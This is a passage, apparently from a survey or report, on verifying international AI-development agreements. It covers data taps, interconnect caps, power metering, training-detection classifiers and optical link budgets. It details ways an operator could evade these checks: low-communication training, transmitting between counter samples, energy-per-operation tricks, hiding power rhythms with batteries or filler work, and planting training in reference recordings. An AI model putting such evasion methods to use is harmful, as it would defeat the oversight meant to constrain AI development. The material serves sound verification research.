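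Each guarantee processor in a FlexHEG would control who can read its chip's outgoing data by generating the session key and sharing it only with approved recipients. In one version, the processors would request approval from an outside body before a job begins. That body would learn which chips work together and could limit their number, without seeing the data they exchange. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic would use about 0.5% of the chip's computing capacity, compared with 3% for NVLink traffic and 11% for memory traffic. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this load, but they would also require changes to the hardware.

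### Whether the missing traffic matters

Cankaya replies that the edge and storage taps still cover a copper rack's connections to everything else, and therefore expects these taps to become more important as racks get larger.

The reply is persuasive for an AI service run secretly for many users. In Cankaya's example, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs produces 100 million tokens per second. Sending out 0.01% of them in the most compact form would take at least 160 kilobits per second. That is 1,600 times the roughly 100 bits per second that Cankaya guesses a Prover could still hide in tightly controlled edge traffic.

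The estimate assumes that data can leave only through the edge. Researchers have sent data from isolated computers by using the computers' memory circuits as crude radio transmitters, at about 1,000 bits per second over three metres and 100 bits per second over seven metres. Cankaya considers such channels negligible if the building has basic defences such as radio jamming. But they are as fast as the hidden channel that would remain at the edge, so the case for edge taps also depends on those defences.

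A secret experiment is harder to rule out because its result may be small enough to get out through the hidden channel at the edge. Cankaya says secret work that stays entirely within a copper rack is arguably the worst case for the Verifier, and that the capacity of hidden channels is the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough on their own.

Mauricio Baker worked on both the RAND paper and Cankaya's research note, which agree on most of the engineering. They differ mainly on how much coverage an agreement requires. The strongest version of Baker and colleagues' requirement is that taps independently check everything the chips do. Cankaya asks whether taps, alongside other measures, can make large violations hard to hide. Edge and storage taps come much closer to meeting that lower requirement.

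External devices may also become less adequate over time. Baker and colleagues expect them to leave room for a relatively small share of undeclared computing. That share could conceal more dangerous work as developers learn to build capable models with less computation and as the total supply grows. They therefore consider such devices most suitable for the early stages of an agreement, or for longer if society becomes better able to withstand the harm a hidden system could cause.

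## The case for starting with meters and counters already in place

Taps at the edge of the building and taps next to the chips both record what the machines send, even if only as hashes. Under a third proposal, the Verifier would look only at how much data they send. Data centres already meter their electricity, and their network cards and switches already count the bytes they handle. Large-scale training requires far more communication between machines than inference does, so byte counts could reveal a forbidden training run. An *interconnect limit*, which caps the data rate between groups of chips, could also make such a run too slow to be worthwhile.

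Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough for prompts and answers but too slow for gradients. Scher and Thiergart think operators could build this with minor modifications to existing technology. The Verifier would need physical access to the chips, but not to the code running on them. Such a cap would hinder a second training run inside the same cluster, which edge and storage taps miss, provided the run has to cross the capped links.

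### The gap between training and inference

During training, many copies of a model work on different batches of text at once. After each step, the copies pool their gradients so they all make the same correction. Copies that only answer users don't pool gradients.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. With two bytes for each parameter's gradient, one copy of the model produces

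671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB per step

The chips that hold the copy send about this much and receive as much back. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.34 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 270 GB/s

For inference, they assume a group of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, which is at the high end of published measurements. At two bytes per token, the group needs

72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens/s × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

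Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the estimates imprecise because step times vary a great deal, but even a hundredfold error would leave a wide gap.

In the streaming format behind Cankaya's estimate of edge traffic, each token takes up about 250 bytes rather than two. At that size the same 72 GPUs would send 180 MB/s, and the gap would shrink to about 1,500. An operator under a tight cap would have to send bare tokens over the capped links and add the rest of the formatting elsewhere.

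### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud and published the results in July 2026. Each server had two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server read the network counters, and Prometheus, a widely used database for such measurements, sampled them every 15 seconds. The graphs show five-minute averages, each covering about 20 samples.

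For the forbidden work, they continued training two language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a version of Mixtral with 3.7 billion. They split each model across all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

Among the permitted workloads, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged about 10 kB/s of traffic while answering text prompts on a single server. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, peaked at about 700 kB/s. Generating five-second video clips produced less traffic than generating images, because each clip took so long to compute that there was little data to send. All three workloads stayed below the 1 MB/s threshold that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose.

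Image generation came close to the threshold, though, at only one request every two seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to requests, it would reach the threshold at about 0.7 requests per second, which a busy commercial service would easily exceed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend fitting the cap to the work a cluster does. A cluster that serves images would need a looser cap, which would also leave more room for training.

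Loading a model also breaks the limit. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which would take 39 hours to send at 1 MB/s. The limit could exempt occasional bursts, or the weights could pass through a server that the Verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is permitted before releasing it at full speed. The server looks safer, because some training methods also communicate in occasional bursts.

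### Training that communicates rarely

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to imitate a Prover trying to stay under the threshold. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model again, with one copy on each server and an exchange every 500 steps.

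Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady stream, there was no traffic except for occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s. These were still far above 1 MB/s, and they set off the alarm.

That result depended more on how this attempt was run than on DiLoCo itself, because the servers sent each exchange as fast as the link allowed. If the Prover instead spread the same data out evenly at 1 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take 116 days, but the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take only 28 hours. A second alarm, which goes off when more than 2 GB passes in an hour, would stretch the 28 hours to 50. For a small model, then, the threshold stops ordinary training but only delays low-communication training.

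The second alarm also makes up for a weakness in the first alarm's sampling. Gradient exchanges finish in milliseconds, but the first alarm checks the rate only at the end of each 15-second interval, so a Prover could transmit between samples. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that finer sampling would take considerable engineering. A hard cap avoids the problem because it slows all traffic, including traffic between samples.

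### How tight the cap would have to be

Published proposals for data rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests 100 kB/s per rack. The figure is based on Google's usage. Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents of computing in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. For a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, that averages about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kB, per second. But the average covers all of Google's chips, including any that were training models or sitting idle, so a rack serving users at full load would need more.

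Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's design brief, recommends a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for a rack of 72 GPUs. It estimates that a rack working mainly on images might take in 30 to 60 MB/s, and sets the cap at no less than twice that so that honest operators never notice it.

The choice matters most for low-communication training. Take a model with a trillion parameters, small enough for one rack to hold a training copy, and suppose the racks exchange one byte per parameter after every 500 steps of ten seconds each. The steps take 83 minutes. The exchange takes anything from two hours to four months:

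| Cap per rack | Time to send 1 TB | Slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | about 2,000 times |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | about 200 times |
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | about 2.6 times |

These figures assume that the method works as well for such a model as for small ones. Lucid Computing cites INTELLECT-1, whose developers cut communication between groups of chips roughly 400-fold, but that model has only about 10 billion parameters. However, Clymer expects that developers could compress the exchanged changes about a hundredfold, which could bring the slowdown at 1 MB/s below tenfold.

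Lucid Computing's looser cap is meant for models too large for one rack. The brief assumes that today's leading models have about 6 trillion parameters and estimates that training one with 60 trillion would take about 480 TB of memory. A rack has 30.5 TB, including the memory of its main processors, so a single copy of the model would need 16 racks. Each rack would hold some of the model's layers and pass its intermediate results to the next.

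Every token would then cross between racks 30 times, 15 on the way forward through the layers and 15 on the way back. Each crossing carries about 8 kilobytes after fourfold compression. Without a cap, a rack could process 12,000 tokens per second, which requires

12,000 tokens/s × 30 crossings × 8 kB ≈ 2.9 GB/s

This is about 24 times what the cap allows. To get from there to its headline figure of at least 350, Lucid Computing adds a *random router*, which sends each incoming request to a rack chosen by chance. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that a given message needs, so the Prover would have to send it about 16 times on average:

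24 × 16 ≈ 380

Much of the protection therefore depends on the router. If the Prover could choose which racks sit behind each router, it could group racks with the same layers, and the slowdown would drop to about 25, according to the brief. The brief recommends that auditors control which racks go behind each router and reshuffle them regularly. Lucid Computing used Anthropic's Claude to produce the estimates and has not yet built the system or tested it against attack.

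### Counters and limiters on existing network cards

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, with no capital spending. Recent AI servers already contain much of the hardware. According to Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture*, each server tray in its GB300 racks has a BlueField-3, a type of programmable network card called a *data processing unit* (DPU). Nvidia's *Networking Solutions* describes software the company supplies to collect the card's counter readings and display them on a dashboard. AMD sells a DPU with similar measuring functions, for use in the networks that connect AI servers to users.

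Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design used DPUs in 2026 to build a prototype limiter that caps the data rate of a whole tray. They take its success as further evidence that interconnect limits are viable. Counting and slowing traffic is easier for a DPU than recording it. In Amodo's hashing tests, the BlueField-3 processed data at well below the speed of a 400 Gb/s link, but a byte counter doesn't need the contents.

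But only part of a tray's traffic passes through the DPU. Nvidia's *Networking Hardware* assigns it to the management and storage network, where it can handle about 480 Gb/s. Gradients travel between trays through four other cards, which together can carry 3,200 Gb/s. Capping only the DPU would leave the main training network uncapped, so the operator would also have to cap or disconnect those cards. Clymer judges that, with a year's notice, governments could securely remove the fast cables between racks and limit the bandwidth of the remaining connections.

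The method avoids several difficulties of taps. The Verifier learns how much data moved and when, which may hint at the kind of model in use but does not expose prompts or weights. Encryption does not affect byte counts, so it does not matter if chips keep their keys secret from the operator. The Verifier also does not have to rerun computations, so it does not need a trusted cluster or results that repeat exactly.

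### Taking the limiter out of the Prover's hands

In the July experiment, the monitoring program ran on the servers it was monitoring. A Prover could alter the program, change its readings, or add a network card the program does not monitor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version is trivial to deceive. They propose it for building confidence within one country, where a company might adopt it voluntarily, and not as a defence against a state.

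A hardware version would remove this weakness. Lucid Computing would put a separate limiting device on the link between each rack and the rest of the network. The device would only have to count and delay packets, so manufacturers could build it from standard parts. The two sides could each make one and connect the two in series, so the cap would hold as long as either device enforced it.

A hard cap also leaves less to argue about than an alarm does, because once a device has held traffic back, nobody has to judge whether the cause was cheating or a fault. A failed check does require that judgement. Cankaya points out in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* that false accusations will destroy the agreement if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation, but a cheat can blame malfunctions if the Verifier accepts every excuse.

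Inspectors would still have to check that no other link exists. Lucid Computing's design calls for cameras, sealed enclosures, spot checks and a search of each server for hidden wireless parts. But small leaks would matter less here than for taps. According to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, channels of a few kilobits per second are useless for training in which copies of a model pool their gradients at every step. At 5 kilobits per second, copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years.

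The secure version would also take more than a few weeks of work. Under Lucid Computing's design, each rack could only answer requests that arrive through the router. Models now often search the web or run code while answering, and those tasks would have to move to machines outside the rack. Because successive messages in a conversation may reach different racks, the user's software would have to resend the whole conversation each time. Lucid Computing thinks services that only generate text could adapt with modest changes, but expects much more disruption for research, debugging and fine-tuning.

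### Dangerous work that needs little communication

Better hardware would not help against training that inherently stays under the cap. The most important example is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of the computing goes into making the attempts, which is inference. Clymer argues that a developer could produce the attempts on monitored chips and calculate the weight updates in a much smaller hidden cluster. The cap would slow the delivery of updated weights to the monitored chips, but Clymer doubts that this alone would slow training much.

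Clymer would therefore add at least one more check. The Verifier could have the chips' memory erased every few minutes, so that no unapproved model survives there for long. It could require proof that declared inference uses more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory. Or it could rerun a sample of the answers, precisely enough to leave almost no room for other output. Clymer guesses that with current algorithms, developers would need at least a year to find a way around any of these checks, unless AI was already speeding up their research. But rerunning answers would require the taps and trusted cluster that a cap was meant to avoid.

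Fine-tuning can also stay under an interconnect cap. LoRA, a popular method, adjusts only a small fraction of a model's weights, so the chips exchange correspondingly less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA or reinforcement learning, and they warn that interconnect limits may not work against either.

Finally, a cap on traffic between racks does not limit training within a single rack. By Lucid Computing's figures, training can take as little as eight bytes of memory per parameter, half the usual amount, so a GB200 rack could hold a model of up to about 1.7 trillion parameters. The brief's reference training run would take a single rack about 110 years, so the concern is again smaller jobs such as fine-tuning. Lucid Computing leaves all single-rack training to a second phase, which would add taps and reruns to the cap.

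## What power measurements can show, and how close to the chip they must be made

Training that stays inside one rack sends no gradients to other racks, so interconnect limits don't restrict it and most taps don't detect it. It still uses electricity, so power meters could detect it. Measuring electricity accurately is routine, but working out from the reading how much computing took place, or what kind, is much harder. The difficulty depends partly on where the meter is.

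### From the building's supply to the chip

Electricity companies already meter data centres for billing, which requires no change to the servers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives an error of 0.1% for the best meters on the US grid and 0.2% or 0.5% for other common types. However, about 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour. These readings are enough to calculate total energy use, but are far too infrequent to show the repeated rises and falls in power during a training run.

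The building's total also includes cooling, which according to Parshall adds 30 to 110% to what the servers use. If the servers draw 100 megawatts (MW), the building could draw 130 to 210 MW. The Verifier would need another meter on the cooling equipment to separate server power from cooling power.

Rack power supplies already report their consumption, but Meta found the readings consistently too high in a cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The power supplies overestimate to keep the racks safely within their power budget (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, 2026). Meta corrects the readings with more accurate sensors on the electrical panels, each of which feeds several racks. A Verifier could instead add a meter at the rack's power distribution unit, again without altering any server. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect meters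 added to racks or to the building's supply to take about ten readings per second (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

Even when a power meter covers only one server, much of its reading comes from parts other than the GPUs. Nvidia's DGX H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), of which its eight 700-watt GPUs account for 5.6 kW. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a replacement the company is developing for the module that manages a server. The new module would sign the power readings so that nobody could change them unnoticed, but an operator would have to fit one in every server.

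Nvidia's data-centre chips contain their own power sensors. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour tested such sensors in more than 70 GPUs and checked those on their own test bench against an external meter. The error was about 5% of the reading, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip, compared with the 5 watts given in Nvidia's documentation. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power for only 25% of the running time, so the same program on an A100 could appear to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts. The readings update about ten times per second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source alternative. The more serious weakness for verification is that the readings pass through software that the Prover controls.

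Yang and colleagues measured power independently at the chip by running all the current on the GPU's supply cables through an external meter, which took 5,000 readings per second. To fit the meter, they had to mount the GPU on an extension cable and add a board that diverted the power from the motherboard slot. This is manageable on a desktop test bench, but Baker and colleagues expect that precise chip-level metering in data centres may require redesigned servers.

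A clamp-on probe can sense current without being inserted into the circuit. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, closed a flexible coil around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200. The coil senses the current's magnetic field, and they recorded its signal 10 million times per second. But the coil responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles per second, so it can show a pattern but cannot measure total energy. Many AI servers mount their GPUs on a shared board, which leaves no separate cable to clamp.

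### Three methods of compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check whether the declared work is all the work a cluster did. All three assume that the Verifier has already confirmed the declared work by other means, such as rerunning samples of it.

One method asks very little of the meter, which only has to show how many hours each chip was active. The Verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

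chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, and training commonly reaches about 50%. If a Prover achieves 50% but the Verifier assumes 40%, declared work that took 80% of the chip-hours will appear to account for all of them, leaving a fifth free for hidden work. If the Verifier assumes 50% but an honest Prover achieves only 40%, a fifth of the chip-hours will be unexplained and the Prover will wrongly appear to be hiding work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable efficiency and giving honest Provers technical help to reach it.

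Another method estimates the number of operations from energy:

N = ∫ P(t) × e(M(t)) dt

Here P is the chips' power draw in watts, e is the number of operations they perform per joule, and M is any other measurements that help estimate e, such as the chips' temperature. Baker and colleagues describe e as operations per watt, but a watt is a joule per second, so the formula only works with operations per joule.

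N counts every operation the hardware executed, including repeated calculations. Training programs often recompute intermediate results because that is faster than fetching them from memory. The rules would therefore have to cap how many hardware operations the Prover may claim for each declared operation.

The same energy reading can also fit different kinds of work. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. Server 1's reading fits either 100 units of task A or 200 units of task B, while server 2's fits either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The Prover declares 100 units of A on server 1 and 100 of B on server 2, but actually runs 200 units of B on server 1 and 200 of A on server 2. It can then show results for all the declared work while hiding half of the work it did. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would accept only declarations that assign each task to the server that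 handles it best.

The remaining method compares how power draw changes over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, and counts only the chip-hours in which the two match. This could expose a more efficient program that the Prover has kept secret, because changing the program may also change the pattern. But the Prover might find a way to do the declared work in fewer hours and imitate the work's usual pattern for the rest of the time.

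### What a cluster of 100,000 chips could hide

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, to measure how much hidden computing the energy method would miss even with a perfect meter. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 across five number formats, from 32 bits down to 8. It also varied by a factor of almost two with the values being multiplied, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied values.

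A Prover can exploit the fact that some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. In the experiment, an honest run multiplied numbers that take a lot of energy. A cheating run performed the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less, and used the energy it saved for hidden 8-bit work. Both runs used the same total energy, yet the hidden work equalled up to 41% of what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared 16-bit format.

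Kimpson and colleagues also calculated an upper limit. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy available for hidden work limits it to

(h × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.132) ÷ 0.51

Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden operation uses at least 0.51. The 0.132, also in picojoules per operation, reflects uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The hidden work must also fit into the time left over. Because 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, that time allows at most 2 × (1 − h). The Prover can hide the most work when the energy and time limits are equal, at h = 0.42. In that worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

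The meter's own error is tiny by comparison. A fully loaded A100 draws about 370 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 37 MW, and an error of 0.5% is 185 kW. If the Prover spent all of that on the cheapest hidden operations, it would power

185,000 W ÷ 0.51 pJ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, this equals about 1,200 chips running at full speed. The table sets that figure beside Kimpson and colleagues' results, multiplied by 100,000:

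| Source of uncertainty | Room for hidden work, in chips at full speed |
|---|---|
| Error of a 0.5% meter | about 1,200 |
| Energy per operation, if the Verifier has checked only the number format | at least 41,000, at most 116,000 |
| The same, after the Verifier reruns the declared work at a known clock speed | at most 34,000 |
| The same, if hidden operations also cost as much as those of a real language model | at most 7,100 |
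| The same, if the chips also stay warm throughout | at most 5,900 |

Multiplying by 100,000 assumes that the Prover cheats in the same way on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and leave the calculation for a whole facility as an open problem. Their upper limits also favour the Prover, because they combine the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest idle power and the least energy-intensive hidden work, which may not all be possible at once. The energy figure of 0.51 comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. For operations in a layer of a real language model, the figure is at least 2.53, which is why 34,000 drops to 7,100.

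But unless the Verifier knows the Prover's clock speed, the limit stays at around 100,000 chips even after the work is rerun. A chip that runs more slowly at a lower voltage uses less energy per operation, and a power meter doesn't show which setting the Prover chose. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method that a Verifier could use today to measure the clock speed, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chips' radio emissions.

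Lucid Computing has set a target for a test on two eight-GPU servers: estimating how much computing an H100 does from its power draw, with an error of at most 10%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 10% error would equal the computing of 10,000 chips. An estimator that meets the target on standard benchmarks could still do much worse against a Prover who chooses numbers that take little power to process.

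A better meter would barely improve measurements of total energy use. Moving the meter closer to the chip helps mainly by excluding the energy used by cooling, fans and other equipment.

### Recognising training by its power pattern

Changes in power draw over time give more information about the kind of work a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 different workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine Nvidia GPU models. Once per second, they recorded nine built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

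Over five rounds, they designed ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It did worst against attackers who had studied its inner workings, catching between 43% and 87% of their new disguises. All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant hardware in or around the chip to guarantee this, so their method shares the main drawback of built-in security features.

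Gargiulo and Kulp's clamp-on probe avoids this problem because the Verifier owns it. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier used only the current, and it separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw when the chip updates the model's weights, because it then spends most of its time waiting for memory. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower sensor would be enough.

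Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, though it had not been trained on them. The fourth mixed occasional LoRA updates into ordinary inference. The classifier caught this 48 to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that checks for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%.

Both experiments required the Verifier to collect examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged whatever looked different. This is close to Baker and colleagues' pattern-matching method. The recordings covered 23.4 hours on one H200, and the check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, despite five kinds of disguise. In continuous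 monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate across 100,000 chips, the Verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms per hour, so it would have to combine evidence from many chips before accusing anyone.

The check works only if its reference recordings cover all permitted activities and contain no hidden training. If the Verifier forgets to record a permitted activity, the alarm goes off almost continuously whenever that activity occurs, so the mistake is obvious. A Prover who secretly trains a model during the recording does more damage, because the check then treats training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the check no longer detected one of the disguised runs. It still caught undisguised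 training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so neither the Verifier's own tests nor everyday operation would have revealed the problem. The models in these recordings were also tiny, at 168 million parameters, and a commercial service would have many more kinds of permitted work to record.

A meter at the building could still detect a large training run, because thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange gradients, roughly once per second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson et al.) simulated this rhythm and tracked it with a sonar technique for following a drifting tone. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary smart meter does not do this, but an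 added meter could.

The most effective disguise tested varied the amount of work in each training step. After a day of monitoring, 13% of runs disguised this way had still escaped detection, but in a small experiment the method needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. The building-level evidence comes entirely from a simulation, so it is weaker than the chip-level evidence. Some genuine inference could also produce a regular rhythm in power use, for example on servers that only process prompts.

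The simulated meter detected runs that made up as little as 20% of the facility's AI load. A single 72-GPU rack in a cluster of 100,000 chips accounts for less than 0.1% of the load. To detect training confined to one rack, the Verifier would therefore need a meter on that rack or closer to the chips.

### Power smoothing

Recognizing patterns in power draw requires the draw to rise and fall, but operators have a legitimate reason to smooth it. When all the chips in a large training run pause at once, demand can instantly drop by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid. Operators smooth the draw either by storing energy between the grid and the chips or by giving the chips filler work during pauses. If they use storage, a meter on the chip side can still measure the fluctuations, but a meter on the grid side measures the smoothed draw.

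Batteries at the building's supply hide the rhythm of the chips' power use only from the building's own meter. The AI company xAI installed Tesla Megapack batteries at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling batteries for high-performance smoothing as an open challenge, so some of the rhythm might still reach the building's meter.

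Storage inside the rack also smooths out the power swings that the rack's meter would otherwise measure. The power supplies in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks contain capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. In a test described in Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, these power supplies largely eliminated the fluctuations at the rack's input and reduced peak demand by 30%. The power draw inside the rack continued to swing.

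A rough calculation shows that 65 joules is about the right size to hide training. Suppose a GPU draws 1,200 watts for 0.7 seconds and then 30% less for 0.3 seconds while it exchanges gradients. Its average draw is 252 watts above the low level, so a perfectly flat input requires the capacitors to absorb

252 W × 0.3 s ≈ 76 J

in every cycle. The capacitors would thus remove most of this swing, though not necessarily that of a slower cycle.

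Energy storage could be added to racks built without it. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype that a Stanford team built with $3,500 worth of parts. The device needs no software changes, so it works with any training job.

Capacitors can also sit next to the GPUs. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how these handle the fastest power swings. If they stored enough energy, they would smooth out the rhythm at a server-level meter too, and only a sensor between the capacitors and the chip would still detect it.

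Filler work can hide the rhythm from all four measuring points because it changes how much power the chip consumes. Nvidia's GB300 has a "power burner" mode that keeps a GPU's consumption steady while it waits for work to resume. Meta's engineers wrote a command that generates dummy work for the same purpose. SemiAnalysis estimates that such work would cost tens of millions of dollars per year in electricity at a gigawatt site. A sensitive probe on the chip's supply might still distinguish filler from real work by its faster fluctuations, but the chip-level experiments did not include this kind of disguise.

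Because energy storage can hide changes in the chips' power use, Kimpson and colleagues recommend placing the meter between the storage and the chips. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. For the GB300, either meter would have to go inside the rack.

Capacitors and batteries have little effect on energy totals, since they return nearly all the energy they take in. Filler work is a bigger problem because it uses energy without adding to the declared operations. A Prover could therefore claim that electricity used for hidden computing went to filler work. An agreement that relies on energy totals would have to restrict filler work or require a trustworthy record of it.

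### Finding undeclared chips

Meters can also help find chips that the Prover never declared. At a declared site, the Verifier can compare the power supplied to the building with the total measured by the meters inside. A difference larger than the measurement error suggests an unmetered load. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 0.5% means that roughly 500 more could go undetected. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

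A search for undeclared clusters has to start from the electricity grid. Parshall examined how well such a search could find clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unregistered. A cluster of that size uses about 26 kW including cooling, about as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, but most use far less at night, whereas a training cluster runs around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged 50 kW or more, only six had a nearly constant load. A cluster on its own meter would therefore be easy to pick out for inspection.

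Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity per year. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility BC Hydro located the sites by comparing readings from about 9,000 devices on its network, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster behind the meter of a much larger customer is harder to find, because its consumption is only a small part of what the meter records. Parshall sees no way to detect such a cluster directly and instead estimates how many suitable hosts inspectors would have to visit. In many scenarios the number is around 30,000 per year, comparable to the number of inspections the US workplace safety agency already carries out. Fewer sites could conceal a larger cluster. One with 20,000 H100s would use about 32 MW, and only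 about fifty industrial sites in the country are large enough to hide it.

These estimates assume that the cluster draws its power from the grid. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that an operator can avoid detection by generating its own electricity. The method also requires electricity companies to cooperate, so it suits a government searching its own territory better than one checking on a rival.

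## Whether optical links can be tapped without breaking them

Power readings can suggest that a cluster is training a model, but a Verifier needs a record of the data passing between machines to check which model it is. On the storage network and the scale-out links, this requires passive taps, which divert some of the light in each fibre to a recorder. The taps have to divert enough light for the recorder to read the data and leave enough for the link's own receiver.

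### How much light a link can spare

Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale:

loss in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power in ÷ power out)

A loss of 3 dB halves the light, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it. The total loss of a link is the sum of the losses of its parts. Power is given in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 milliwatt and −10 dBm is 0.1 milliwatts.

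The *link budget* is the total loss a link can have before it fails. DR4, a common type of 400 Gb/s transceiver, works over up to 500 metres of single-mode fibre and uses four fibres in each direction, each carrying 100 Gb/s. The IEEE standard requires the transmitter to send at least −2.9 dBm and the receiver to work with as little as −5.9 dBm, according to *Optical power strength loss?*, a white paper from Corning, which makes fibre and taps. The budget is the difference, 3.0 dB.

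Cankaya assumes a loss of 0.35 dB per connector and 0.4 dB per kilometre of fibre. Nvidia's reference design has four connectors per link, one at each transceiver and one at each of two patch panels, where technicians rearrange cables. Over the full 500 metres, the link loses

4 × 0.35 dB + 0.5 km × 0.4 dB/km = 1.6 dB

A splitter that takes 10% of the light costs the link 0.46 dB. Imperfections in the splitter add up to 0.2 dB, and the two splices that join it to the fibre add 0.1 dB, for a total of 0.76 dB. The remaining margin is

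3.0 − 1.6 − 0.76 = 0.64 dB

Cankaya calls a margin of at least 1.5 dB feasible, 0.5 to 1.5 dB marginal, and anything less infeasible. The same calculation for a cable with only two connectors, and for a splitter that takes 5%, gives:

| Connectors | Margin without a tap | With a 5% splitter | With a 10% splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
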